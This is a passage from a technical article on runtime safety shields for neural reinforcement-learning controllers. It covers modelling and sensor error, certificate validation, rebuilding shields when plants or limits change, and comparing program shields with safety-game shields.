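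These errors can accumulate, and their direction depends on the plant. For an undamped spring with a natural frequency of 1 radian per second, Euler's method makes the swings grow by 28 percent over 50 seconds. The real swings stay the same size, so the model overstates the danger. For a 1-metre pendulum falling freely from near upright, a small lean can grow 22.9-fold in one second but only 21.8-fold under Euler's method, so the model makes the plant look safer than it is.

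The repair is to add the error to the model as a disturbance e:

s′ = s + f(s, a) × t + e, with |e| ≤ ½Mt²

If the oscillator can be anywhere within its limits of 5 and the force can reach 30, its acceleration can reach 0.6 × 5 + 5 + 125 + 30 = 163. The bound on the position error is then about 0.008 per step, roughly eight times the error in the example, because it has to hold even at the corner where the acceleration is largest. Computing M over a smaller region gives a tighter bound, provided the finished invariant lies inside that region.

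Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants, and suggest more precise methods such as Runge-Kutta. A shield can easily use these methods to predict the next state at run time, but they are much harder to use in the proof. The standard fourth-order version applies the plant's equations four times, each time using the previous result. For a plant with a cubic term, the next state becomes a polynomial of degree 81, and a degree-4 certificate leads to a step condition of degree 324. Euler's method with an error bound is therefore more practical for the proof. Linear plants don't have this problem, because a matrix exponential gives their exact next state and the result is still linear.

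Even an exact model of the samples leaves out what happens between them. Suppose a cart must stay below position 1 and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. At one sample the cart is at 0.998, moving outward at 0.2 and decelerating at 4. Halfway through the step it reaches 1.003, which is unsafe, and by the next sample it is back at 0.998. If both samples are within a limit, the position between them can exceed it by at most Mt²/8, where M is the maximum magnitude of the acceleration and t is the time step. With M = 4, that is 0.005 here, so proving that the samples stay below 0.995 would also keep the cart below 1 between them. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the margin would be a hundred times smaller.

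### Replacing a sine with a polynomial

Gravity accelerates a leaning pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle. The first two terms of the Taylor expansion give sin x ≈ x − x³/6, with x in radians. A linear model keeps only the first term.

| Angle | sin x | x − x³/6 | Error | x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.5000 | 0.4997 | −0.0003 | 0.5236 | +0.0236 |
| 90° | 1.0000 | 0.9248 | −0.0752 | 1.5708 | +0.5708 |

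At 30 degrees, the cubic formula is accurate to within 0.07 percent. At 90 degrees it is 7.5 percent too low, which understates the acceleration of a 1-metre pendulum by about 0.74 radians per second squared. An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes the modeled pendulum easier to catch than the real one.

The proof depends on the approximation only inside the invariant, which for VRL's 90-degree pendulum is much smaller than the limits. The error, sin x − (x − x³/6), always lies between 0 and x⁵/120, so a proof can account for it by adding a disturbance with that range. This disturbance is almost zero near upright, whereas a constant bound would have to allow the 90-degree error everywhere.

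### Where the disturbance bounds come from

All these errors can go into VRL's bounded disturbance term, d. Zhu and colleagues add d to the rate of change, f(s, a), to cover noise and unmodeled dynamics as well as road curvature.

"An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning" assumes that fitting a multivariate normal distribution at run time can give accurate, tight bounds on the disturbance d. But a normal distribution has no bounds. If the designer cuts it off at three standard deviations, a disturbance exceeds the cutoff about once every 370 steps, or every 3.7 seconds at VRL's step length. At five standard deviations, this happens about once every 4.8 hours. Both figures assume that the disturbances are normal and independent from step to step. A gust of wind lasts for many steps, so it could exceed the bound dozens of times in a row.

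Exceeding the bound doesn't necessarily cause a failure, because the plant is usually some distance from the edge of the invariant. But the proof no longer covers that step, and a claim of safety for unlimited time has to cover every step.

Physical limits make better bounds, such as a minimum bend radius set by a road authority or a wind speed above which a drone operator forbids flights. Measurements at run time are still useful as an alarm. The shield already predicts the next state under the network's action, so it can compare the prediction for the action it applied with the next reading. If the difference exceeds the bound used in the proof, the model no longer describes the plant, and the system should slow down, land or stop.

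### Sensor error and delay

The shield also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. At a reading of (2.5, 2), the oscillator's second certificate is about −6.6, so the state appears to be inside the invariant. But if the true velocity is 2.05, the certificate is about +1.7 and the state is outside.

Sensor error also affects the program's action. Suppose the 90-degree pendulum's sensors can be wrong by up to 0.01 radians in angle and 0.02 radians per second in velocity. Its program, −12.05η − 5.87ω, can then return an action off by up to 12.05 × 0.01 + 5.87 × 0.02, or about 0.24. The proof can include this error as a disturbance to the action. The runtime test has to check every state consistent with the reading, just as it checks every possible next state under a disturbance.

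Velocity errors are often larger than they look, because many controllers compute velocity from two angle readings. If each reading can be wrong by 0.01 degrees and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the velocity can be wrong by 2 degrees per second.

Delay can make a verified program unsafe even with perfect sensors. VRL's model assumes that an action takes effect at the moment of measurement. Take the plant s′ = s + a with the program a = −1.2s. Without delay, a plant that starts at 1 moves to −0.2 and then to 0.04. If each action arrives one step late, and no action applies during the first step, the states are

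1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01, −2.55

and the swings keep growing. With limits at 2 in each direction, the delayed program fails on the ninth step.

To fix this, the model can include the previous action as an extra state variable. The pendulum would then have three variables, and a degree-4 certificate would have 35 coefficients instead of 15. The designer also has to guarantee that the computation finishes within the modeled delay.

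### Rounding errors in the certificate

A semidefinite solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when its answer satisfies the conditions to within a small tolerance. For the plant s′ = 0.9s, the polynomial s² − 2 is a valid certificate. Suppose the solver returns s² + 10⁻⁹s − 2. Then

E(s′) − E(s) = −0.19s² − 10⁻¹⁰s

This is positive for s between about −5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0, so the certificate violates the step condition. The violation is harmless in the middle of the invariant, but a similar one at the edge could allow the plant to leave the invariant.

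A separate check can settle whether a certificate is valid. It uses exact fractions, or *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and always rounds outward. For each condition, the check has four steps:

1. Take the coefficients exactly as the shield will store them.
2. Compute the polynomial that the condition requires to be a sum of squares.
3. Compare it with the solver's answer, zᵀQz, and find the largest difference between matching coefficients.
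4. Prove that the smallest eigenvalue of Q is larger than that difference multiplied by the number of rows in Q.

If step 4 succeeds, one can correct Q to match the polynomial exactly and keep Q positive semidefinite, so the condition holds. For a matrix with 6 rows and a largest difference of 10⁻⁸, the smallest eigenvalue has to exceed 6 × 10⁻⁸.

In *Validating Numerical Semidefinite Programming Solvers for Polynomial Invariants* (2016), Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan documented how these numerical solvers give unreliable answers in invariant problems and developed a check on the solver's output. They also proposed "padding" the problem so that the solver leaves enough margin for the answer to survive correction.

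Padding VRL's step condition takes some preparation. When the plant is at rest, s′ equals s, so E(s) − E(s′) is zero and there is no margin. If the rest point is the origin, the designer can remove the linear terms from E's template and the constant 1 from z. None of the five certificates that Zhu and colleagues print has linear terms.

The VRL quadcopter shield that Shi and colleagues print has the linear terms −1.89η + 6.75ω. If that quadcopter can rest level under its program, E must rise on some steps close to level, which VRL's step condition forbids. The region may still be an invariant, since E is about −16 near level, far from the region's edge. The software may have used a looser condition than the VRL paper does, but only checking the finished polynomial could confirm that the shield is valid.

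Zhu and colleagues describe no such check. They use Z3 only to check coverage of the start states, but for a system with two or three variables, it could also use exact arithmetic to search for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. Another approach is to make the original search less dependent on rounding. *Synthesizing Basic Semialgebraic Invariants by Semidefinite Programming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2019) combines numeric solving with symbolic methods for this kind of problem.

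### What Aegis's fidelity test measures

Aegis proves its program safe in a linear model, so Shi and colleagues tested how closely that model follows the original dynamics. They ran each system for 5,000 steps under both sets of dynamics and compared the states. The average error was 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the largest for any system was 9.9 × 10⁻⁸.

These are mean *squared* errors, although the caption of the results table labels them absolute errors. The square root of the average is about 0.00018, or about a hundredth of a degree for an angle in radians. That is still small, but more than 5,000 times the printed figure.

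A low average error can hide larger errors where they matter most. If a plant settles after 25 steps and the two models agree from then on, an overall mean squared error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ allows a typical error of 0.0025 during those 25 steps. A proof needs the largest error in any state within the limits, under any command the shield might allow. For a simulated 1-metre pendulum that uses the true sine, a linear model built at upright is wrong by about 0.0023 radians per second after one step at 30 degrees. A run that stays near upright would not show this error.

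The test also compares the linear model only with the simulator it came from. If the simulator has the wrong mass or leaves out friction, the linear model has the same error and still gets an excellent score. The result supports using a linear approximation for these eight simulators, but it provides no evidence about a physical pendulum or quadcopter.

An engineer can test the model against a real plant by recording states and commands from the hardware, using the model to predict each next state from the one before, and looking at the largest differences between the predicted and recorded states. The recordings have to include states near the limits, where data is hardest to collect safely.

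### A shield that learns the plant

Goodall's shield for plants with unknown equations uses *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict a value and its uncertainty, which is larger where data is scarce. A separate Gaussian process predicts the change in each state variable. To look several steps ahead, the shield feeds each uncertain prediction into the next and approximates the result as a normal distribution at each step.

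Under Goodall's guarantee, the learned model's error estimates are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If they are, a run of T steps stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of the risks allowed at each step. On the simulated one-legged robot, the shield allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step for 1,000 steps, which gives the bound of 0.90. At that simulator's default settings, 1,000 steps last only 8 seconds. Goodall suggests extending the guarantee to unlimited time by shrinking the allowed risk at every step. With a total risk of 0.02, this formula would allow a risk of about 2 in 10¹⁵ at the millionth step, and no realistic amount of data could show that the model is that accurate.

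The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The plant's response varies smoothly enough that a small change in state or action can't cause an arbitrarily large jump.
- The disturbances have known bounds, and the sensor noise is normal with a known variance.
- The predicted distributions are close enough to normal that the shield can ignore their other features.
- The backup controller that the user supplies is linear, and its invariant holds under every possible disturbance and sensor error.

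The last assumption conflicts with normally distributed sensor noise, which has no upper limit. A large enough error would make a linear controller push the plant out of any bounded region unless the actuator's limits prevented it. The assumption also means that the plant is partly known. Goodall computed the invariants with a toolbox that needs a plant model, and built the robot's backup controller by linearizing the simulator. A user would need a trustworthy model near the resting point and could learn the dynamics elsewhere.

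Goodall tested the normality assumption by drawing 5,000 samples at each future step. Most of the reported cart-pole predictions passed, but on the first obstacle-avoidance task 13 of 21 failed, including all from the twelfth step onward. With so many samples, even a small departure from normality can cause a failure, so the failures may not matter much. The larger problem is that 5,000 samples provide almost no information about events with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The samples also came from the learned model, so the test couldn't detect errors in that model.

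All the experiments were simulations, and each result is an average over five training runs. Training began with random experience, and on a physical plant the early violations would have been accidents. Collecting the first data under the backup controller, inside its invariant, would be safer.

### Evidence from hardware

Zhu et al. and Shi et al. also tested their shields only in simulation, and there appears to be no published test of either kind of shield on a physical plant.

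The closest hardware evidence comes from shields based on *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which computes a safe region by solving a partial differential equation. Zhu and colleagues note that this method is limited to about five state variables. Gillula and Tomlin applied it in 2012 to a quadrotor tracking a target on the ground. Fisac and colleagues later used it to protect a real quadrotor while it learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The quadrotor never crashed during learning, even though their safety analysis treated it as a point mass. Their shield compared the quadrotor's motion with the model's predictions and became more cautious when the two disagreed. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance during flight, the quadrotor moved away from it safely.

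This shows that a shield with a simplified model can work on real hardware, at least on one vehicle and with a monitor that detects when the model is wrong. It doesn't test a polynomial certificate or an Aegis threshold, but the same kind of monitor could be added to either shield.

### A checklist for "verified" shields

1. **What does the proof cover?** It should cover the network and shield together. Aegis proves only that its program is safe alone, and tests the threshold.
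2. **From which states, and for how long?** Some proofs cover every start state for unlimited time, others only a fixed number of steps.
3. **Does the model include its own errors?** Look for bounds on the time-step and Taylor errors, and for a margin between samples.
4. **Who set the disturbance bounds, and how?** A physical limit or an enforced operating rule is stronger than a fitted distribution.
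5. **Does the runtime test allow for uncertainty?** It should check every next state that the disturbances, sensor errors and delays permit.
6. **Has anyone rechecked the certificate?** The check should use exact or interval arithmetic and the coefficients in the deployed code.
7. **If the guarantee is a probability, what does it apply to?** A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step is very different from the same risk per year.
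8. **Is there data from the physical plant?** Agreement between two simulators doesn't count, and the data should include states near the limits.

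## Building a new shield when the plant or the limits change

A shield's proof covers one plant model and one set of limits, and either can change. The owner of a quadcopter might hang a camera under it, or a site manager might lower a delivery robot's speed limit. The neural policy can stay as it is in both cases, because the conditions on a VRL certificate involve only the program, the plant model, the start states and the unsafe states. With a program and an invariant for the new situation, the same override rule protects the old network.

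### Finding out what a change breaks

Different changes affect different conditions, so the old certificate E often needs only a partial check.

| Change | Condition to recheck |
|---|---|
| Tighter limits, or a new obstacle | Unsafe condition |
| More start states | Start condition |
| New mass, length, time step or disturbance bound | Step condition |
| Looser limits, or fewer start states | None, though a larger invariant may now exist |
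| A different network | None |

With Aegis, the owner also has to tune the threshold again after any change that could make the system less safe.

For a VRL shield, the procedure is:

1. Enter the change in the plant model or the sets.
2. Check the old E against the affected condition. If it still holds, keep the old program and invariant.
3. If it fails, keep the old program and search for a new E.
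4. If that search fails too, fit a new program and prove it safe, splitting the start states if necessary.
5. Deploy the program, the invariant and the plant model together.

Step 5 matters even when the old certificate survives, because an old plant model would make the shield's predictions wrong.

Zhu and colleagues go straight to step 4. They write that their design lets them synthesize new shields from existing ones, but their published algorithm starts every search with all coefficients at zero. Trying steps 2 and 3 first could save most of the running time. On a pendulum, searching for a degree-4 certificate took about 23 seconds, while building a complete new shield took eight minutes or more.

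When a safety limit tightens, adding a constant to the old certificate may be enough to repair it. The one-variable plant from earlier, with s′ = 0.9s, start states |s| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |s| ≥ 2, had the certificate E = s² − 2. If the limit tightens to 1.2, the old invariant contains unsafe states, because E is −0.56 at s = 1.2. But E is at most −1 on the start states and at least −0.56 on the new unsafe states, so E + 0.7 is negative on the start states and positive on the unsafe ones. The new certificate, s² − 1.3, also meets the step condition, because the constant cancels out of E(s′) − E(s). Adding a suitable constant works whenever the largest value of E on the start states is below its smallest value on the new unsafe states.

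A change in the plant can be equally harmless. The same plant is s′ = s + ba, with b = 0.1 and the program a = −s. Under this program the next state is (1 − b)s, and a stronger actuator means a larger b. The original certificate, s² − 2, remains valid for any b between 0 and 2, so the actuator could become 20 times as strong without affecting the proof. At b = 2.1 the program overshoots by more each time (s′ = −1.1s), and no certificate can prove it safe. With this b, a gentler program, a = −0.5s, gives s′ = −0.05s, and the original certificate proves it safe.

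### Tightening the pendulum's limits from 90 to 30 degrees

Zhu and colleagues tried this on the pendulum with the 90-degree limits. They imagined moving it to a device like a Segway, which must not swing far or fast, and lowered the limits on both angle and angular velocity to 30. The old invariant extended past the new limits, so they synthesized a new program and a smaller invariant without changing the network.

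In 1,000 runs without the new shield, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. With the shield, it never entered that region. The shield replaced 414 of 5 million actions, or about 0.008 percent.

They don't report which limit the network broke, but the velocity limit seems more likely. A controller that brings the pendulum from 20 degrees to upright in half a second has to average 40 degrees per second. Such a quick recovery was good control under the old limits but violates the new ones, even though the pendulum is moving in the right direction. Retraining would have to make the network recover more slowly, whereas the shield only has to block actions that would break the limit.

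### Four changed environments

Zhu and colleagues also trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, and moved them to environments that differed from the training environments. Each new shield needed only one linear program and prevented the failures that occurred without it.

| Change | Unsafe runs, network alone | Synthesis | Interventions | Share of decisions | Overhead |
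|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 | 0.0002% | 2.91% |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 | 0.17% | 8.11% |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 | 0.14% | 6.53% |
| Self-driving, obstacle added | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 | 2.2% | 8.42% |

The two pendulum changes produced almost the same number of failures, possibly because both weaken the motor's effect by a similar amount. The acceleration from a given push is inversely proportional to mass times length squared. If the original pendulum weighed 1 kg and was 1 metre long, that product rises from 1 to 1.30 with the extra mass and to 1.32 with the extra length.

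The larger networks took at least 1,500 seconds to train, so building a shield was between 2.6 and 6.3 times as fast. But Zhu and colleagues didn't retrain any of the networks for the changed environments, and continuing training from the existing weights might have taken much less than 1,500 seconds. Also, in their main experiments, which used smaller networks, the shields for the 23-degree pendulum, CartPole and the eight-car platoon took longer to build than the networks took to train.

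A better reason to rebuild the shield is that retraining the network doesn't prove that it is safe. An owner who retrains it still needs a shield, or some other proof of safety, for the new environment.

### An obstacle that the network was not trained to avoid

Only the unsafe set changed for the self-driving car, not its dynamics, yet this case needed more than 12 times as many interventions as either pendulum. A heavier pendulum still has to stay upright, so the network's usual action is roughly right, though sometimes too weak. With a new obstacle, an action that used to be right can cause a collision.

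The network may steer toward the obstacle again after each override, because its weights are fixed and its training did not connect that part of the road with danger. The shield intervened 108 times per run on average, or for about one second in every 50. If all the interventions came in the 203 runs that would otherwise have failed, the program drove for an average of more than five seconds in each.

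The proof guarantees that the car won't hit the obstacle, but not that it will get past it. If the network keeps steering toward the obstacle and the program keeps steering away, the car could remain at the edge of the invariant indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues report no settling times or other performance measures for the changed environments, so their results don't show whether this happened.

If the new shield intervenes often after a change, that is a reason to retrain the network eventually. The shield can protect the car in the meantime.

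### Noticing the change and staying safe until the new shield is ready

In all these experiments, the researchers knew exactly what had changed and built the new shield before the test began. On a working plant, someone first has to notice the change. No sensor can detect a new speed limit, so a person has to enter it. A change in mass affects the plant's motion, so the alarm described earlier may detect it by comparing predicted and measured states.

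But that alarm can miss a change until the plant is already in trouble. For example, a 1 kg pendulum, 1 metre long, might become 0.3 kg heavier. At the corner of the start set, VRL's program pushes with a force of about −6.3, and the extra mass changes the velocity after one step by about 0.015 radians per second. At a lean of one degree, the difference is about 0.0005. If the velocity sensor can be wrong by 0.02, a single reading won't reveal either difference. Averaging many readings helps if the sensor's errors are random. A deliberate test push while the pendulum is close to upright also helps.

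Synthesizing the new shield takes four to ten minutes, while an uncontrolled pendulum falls in about a second. For a planned change, such as a new load, the owner can build the shield in advance. After an unexpected change, the owner can stop a conveyor belt until the new shield is ready, but can't pause a quadcopter in flight.

A plant that can't stop while its shield is rebuilt needs a fallback shield proved for a range of conditions. In the one-variable example, the program a = −s and the certificate s² − 2 cover every actuator strength b from 0 to 2. A designer who expects b to stay between 0.05 and 0.2 could prove the program for that range and have the runtime test check the predicted next state at both ends. The designer then wouldn't need to rebuild the shield while b stayed in that range. This shield would reject more actions than one built for the exact value of b, so it makes sense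 to use it only until the exact one is ready.

### Swapping shields while the plant is running

The new shield's guarantee begins only when the plant's state is inside the new invariant. If the old shield's guarantee holds until then, the two proofs cover the plant without a gap. The controller should therefore evaluate the new certificate at the current state before it switches shields.

In the tightened one-variable example, the new invariant covers |s| ≤ 1.14. A plant at s = 1.18 is inside the new limit of 1.2 but outside the new invariant. The old program takes it to 1.06 in one step, which is inside the new invariant, so the controller can then switch. A plant at s = 1.3 would already violate the new limit when it took effect. For a planned tightening, the operator should bring the plant into the new invariant before applying the new limit. Returning the plant to any start state is enough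 if the new invariant covers the same start states as the old one.

A change in the plant is harder to handle because the old program's proof no longer applies. If the current state is outside the new invariant, the controller needs the same recovery simulation that is used when a shield starts outside its invariant, run with the new program and model.

### Repairing the specification

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the detection and the rebuilding for systems with a finite number of states. GR(1) is a logical format that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees that the controller must meet. When their checker detects a broken assumption, the system pauses normal operation, weakens the assumptions to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If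 no controller can meet the old guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the system weakens the guarantees as well.

One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees contradict each other, and the repair changes the first so that the pump must run at high water only if there is no methane. In tests where the assumption failed, the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules every time, while a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also satisfied them every time but earned much less reward (−1,018 compared with −765).

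In the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The adaptive shield again had a perfect safety record. Its average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built in advance with the correct oxygen model.

These scores measure success against the repaired guarantees, which may be weaker than the original ones. For the mine pump, the change is sensible and easy to read. On a pendulum, an equivalent repair might move the limit from 30 degrees to 35, and someone responsible for the machine should have to approve that change. The pause is also a problem for any plant that can't wait.

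Georgescu and colleagues also claim that the new shield always covers the current state, which would make every swap possible. They derive this from the fact that the repaired assumptions fit the events so far and the repaired guarantees permit everything the old ones did, but that doesn't seem to be enough. For example, a submarine ten steps from the surface with 15 units of oxygen would surface with five left if it used one unit per step, but it would need 20 under a new assumption of two units per step. The events so far fit the new assumption, and a submarine that had been more cautious from the start could have stayed safe, but this one no longer has enough oxygen. Checking the current state before every swap is safer than relying on the claim.

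### Shields that adjust as they run

Another approach is to include bounds on unknown quantities in the shield's proof, so that new measurements can change the bounds without requiring a new proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields of this kind, in which a separate module tightens the bounds as data arrives and the safety condition stays fixed.

For example, a car whose brakes can decelerate it by at least B can stop from speed v within a distance of v²/(2B). One proof can cover every value of B. At 10 m/s, a cautious initial bound of 2.5 m/s² requires the car to stay 20 metres from an obstacle. If measurements later establish a bound of 5 m/s², the shield can let the car come within 10 metres with no new synthesis. The bound has to remain true, though, and one measured on a dry road may be wrong after rain.

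*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that adapts to changes in mass, friction, gravity and similar quantities without measuring them directly. The method predicts the next state with a weighted sum of basis functions trained on 1,000 simulated episodes. While the robot runs, a small least-squares calculation updates the weights from recent transitions. The policy network receives the weights as extra inputs, so unlike VRL's network, it has to be trained for this method.

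Their shield draws several candidate actions from the network and predicts where each would lead. It then uses *conformal prediction* to set a safety margin from recent prediction errors, and subtracts that margin from each action's safety score. In the basic form of conformal prediction, with 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 percent, the margin is the second-largest error. The shield chooses among the actions that still count as safe with the margin subtracted. If there are none, it takes the action with the best score, which may be unsafe.

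This is a much weaker guarantee than an invariant. Kwon and colleagues bound the long-run share of unsafe steps by

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and ε, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for the lack of safe actions. Even with ε at 0, a δ of 2 percent allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. With ε at 1, the bound is 100 percent and means nothing. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it can approve an action that leaves a car moving too fast to stop.

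The shield nevertheless handled changes well in simulation. Kwon and colleagues trained with parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 and tested with values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5. Combined with a safety term in training, the shield gave a better balance of reward and violations than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. It made episodes 5 to 45 percent slower to run. For a robot that can tolerate occasional violations and whose load changes every few minutes, such a shield may be more useful than a proof that stops applying whenever the load changes.

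Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a plant model. They learn a finite model from the network's experience during training and regularly rebuild the shield from it. The learning algorithm merges situations that look alike, so the shield can block an action that resembles an earlier mistake. The shield permits any action for which it has no data, because blocking such actions would stop the network from exploring.

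The shield is therefore safe only once the learned model matches the system, and it learns about dangers largely from violations. It reduced training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77 percent on a car-racing task, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 on a grid task with two robots. Rebuilding the shield added up to two and a half hours to training. The method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A change in the plant would break that assumption because the new records would contradict the old ones, so the owner would probably have to discard the old data and accept a new round of violations.

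### Repairing the controller itself

If the owner can edit the controller, they can correct it only where it fails instead of building a new shield. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ReachECO. It computes the states the plant could reach under the controller and checks whether any are unsafe. Blocking the last action before a violation may be too late, so the method searches backward, one step at a time, for a point where a different action leads to a safe continuation. It then changes the controller's output there and verifies the result again.

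ReachECO repairs controllers that assign one action to each cell in a finite grid over the state space, so it can patch individual cells without changing the others. On an adaptive cruise control task, it repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time, taking an average of 19 seconds with collisions as the only specified unsafe states and full braking available as the repair. For a simulated car, it changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The original controller had completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, but the verifier couldn't certify it, either because of a rare fault or because the reachability calculation overestimated the states the car could reach.

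Kresse and colleagues also tested retraining on the cruise control task. After 200,000 further training steps with a tool called STLGym, none of the networks was completely safe even in simulation, and some lost much of their reward. Retraining on failures found by a verifier produced certified controllers, but it required a list of the states from which no controller could stay safe. One version of this method altered about 97 percent of the controller's behaviour, compared with about 8 percent for ReachECO when given the same information.

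Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers that were unsafe in their original environments, and didn't test a change of plant. But ReachECO takes the dynamics and the unsafe states as inputs, so an owner could run it again after a change. The repaired controller is simpler to operate than a shielded network because it needs no runtime prediction or override. But its proof applies only to that controller, while a VRL shield's proof still holds if the network changes. ReachECO can't repair the ordinary neural networks that VRL protects, or a controller whose vendor doesn't allow changes. Kresse and colleagues name systems with more variables as the main remaining difficulty.

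## Choosing between a program shield and a safety-game shield

A program shield depends on finding one controller and proving it safe. To compute a shield from a *safety game*, an algorithm goes through every state of a finite model of the plant and works out which actions keep the plant safe from there, so no controller is needed in advance. The choice between them depends mostly on how many variables affect safety, what kind of rule the shield has to enforce, and whether the actions are continuous.

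### Solving a safety game

The game is played between the controller and its environment. In each state, the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks the next state from those the model allows after that action. The controller wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The environment represents everything the controller can't decide, such as wind, other vehicles, or the plant's exact position inside a grid cell.

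The algorithm starts with every state that isn't unsafe and keeps removing the ones that can't be defended:

```
safe = all states that are not unsafe
repeat:
    lost = states in safe where every action has
           a possible next state outside safe
    safe = safe - lost
until lost is empty
```

It always finishes, because the model is finite and every round except the last removes at least one state.

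For example, a vehicle might move along a track with positions 0 to 4, where 4 is unsafe. Its speed is 0 or 1, so there are ten states, written as (position, speed). At each step, the position increases by the old speed, and the controller sets the new speed to 1 ("go") or 0 ("brake").

The starting set leaves out (4, 0) and (4, 1). From (3, 1) the vehicle moves to position 4 whatever the controller does, so the first round removes that state. From (2, 1), "go" leads to (3, 1), which is lost, but "brake" leads to (3, 0), where the vehicle can stay. The second round finds nothing more to remove. Seven states are left:

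| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) | Go or brake |
| (2, 1) | Brake |
| (3, 0) | Brake |

This table is the whole shield. At run time it looks up the current state and needs no prediction.

A vehicle that takes longer to stop needs more rounds. Suppose the speed can be as high as 2 and changes by at most 1 per step. The vehicle moves from (1, 2) to position 3 with a speed of at least 1. The first round has already removed (3, 1) and (3, 2), so the second round removes (1, 2), two steps before any collision.

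If the original vehicle is on ice, it may slide one position farther than it should when it moves. From (2, 1) it may land on position 4 under either action, so that state is also losing, and the shield has to brake at (1, 1). The result is the same whether the slide happens every time or once in a million steps, because a safety-game shield must keep the vehicle safe under every possible response.

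### Rules about order and timing

VRL's safety condition is a set of states to avoid. Some rules are about sequences instead. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each time the inflow valve opens or closes, it has to keep that setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In linear temporal logic, the rule for closing is

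G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

A *safety automaton* enforces such a rule by storing only as much of the past as the rule requires. For the tank, it tracks whether the valve is open or closed and for how long, up to three seconds. Each state of the game pairs one state of the plant model with one state of the automaton, and the tank's game has 602 such states.

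Solving the safety game produces limits that nobody wrote down. The shield won't open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 2 litres per second could then flow in for three seconds and the level must stay below 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because after closing, the valve must stay shut for three seconds while the tank loses up to 1 litre per second.

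VRL's proof requires the next state to be a polynomial in the current one. A timer added to the state to express the valve rule would break this requirement, because it resets to zero whenever the valve moves. Running a separate timing shield alongside a program shield would not automatically be safe either. The program might need to open the valve during the three seconds when the timing rule forbids it, so the two shields need a joint proof that there is always an action that satisfies both.

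Safety games can't enforce a requirement that something eventually happen. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at some point. Only the conference room rule is a safety rule. A robot that hasn't reached the break room may still go later, so no finite record of its movements is enough to prove a violation, and removing states can't enforce the requirement.

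### Offering a set of actions or correcting one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect the solved game to a network. A *preemptive* shield gives the network a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield lets the network choose first and replaces the action only if it could lead to a lost state.

Many networks with a finite set of actions score each action. The shield can then discard the forbidden actions and apply the highest-scoring one that remains, which preserves more of the learned policy than switching to a fixed program. A network that outputs a single number provides no alternative, so the shield has to correct that number. The basic post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, fixed in advance.

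The earlier shields of Bloem and colleagues also correct outputs, but unlike VRL, they limit how long a correction lasts. After an error, their *k-stabilizing* shields may depart from the original output for at most k steps in a row, provided that no second error occurs in that time.

If the owner can still train the network, doing so with the shield in place can greatly improve performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares shielding during training with shielding only afterward on cruise control, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The controller trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912. The controller shielded only after training had a cost of 11,371 when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Choosing the safe actions to minimize cost reduced that figure by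 only 5 percent and raised the number of interventions from 13.5 to 17.4 (presumably per run).

### Which kind leaves the network more freedom

The solution of a safety game is the largest set of states that any controller can keep safe within the game's finite model. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly prove that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

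A program's invariant covers only states from which that program stays safe. On the track, a program that holds the vehicle's current speed is safe only when the vehicle is standing still. Its invariant contains four states, (0, 0) to (3, 0), and a VRL shield built on it would never let the vehicle move. A program that always brakes is safe from all seven states, so its shield would be as permissive as the game's. Solving the game finds these seven states without anyone having to think of the braking program.

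But on a continuous plant, the finite model is an approximation. The usual method divides the state space into rectangular cells and treats each cell as one state. A cell counts as safe only if a single action works from every point in it, which can eliminate the advantage.

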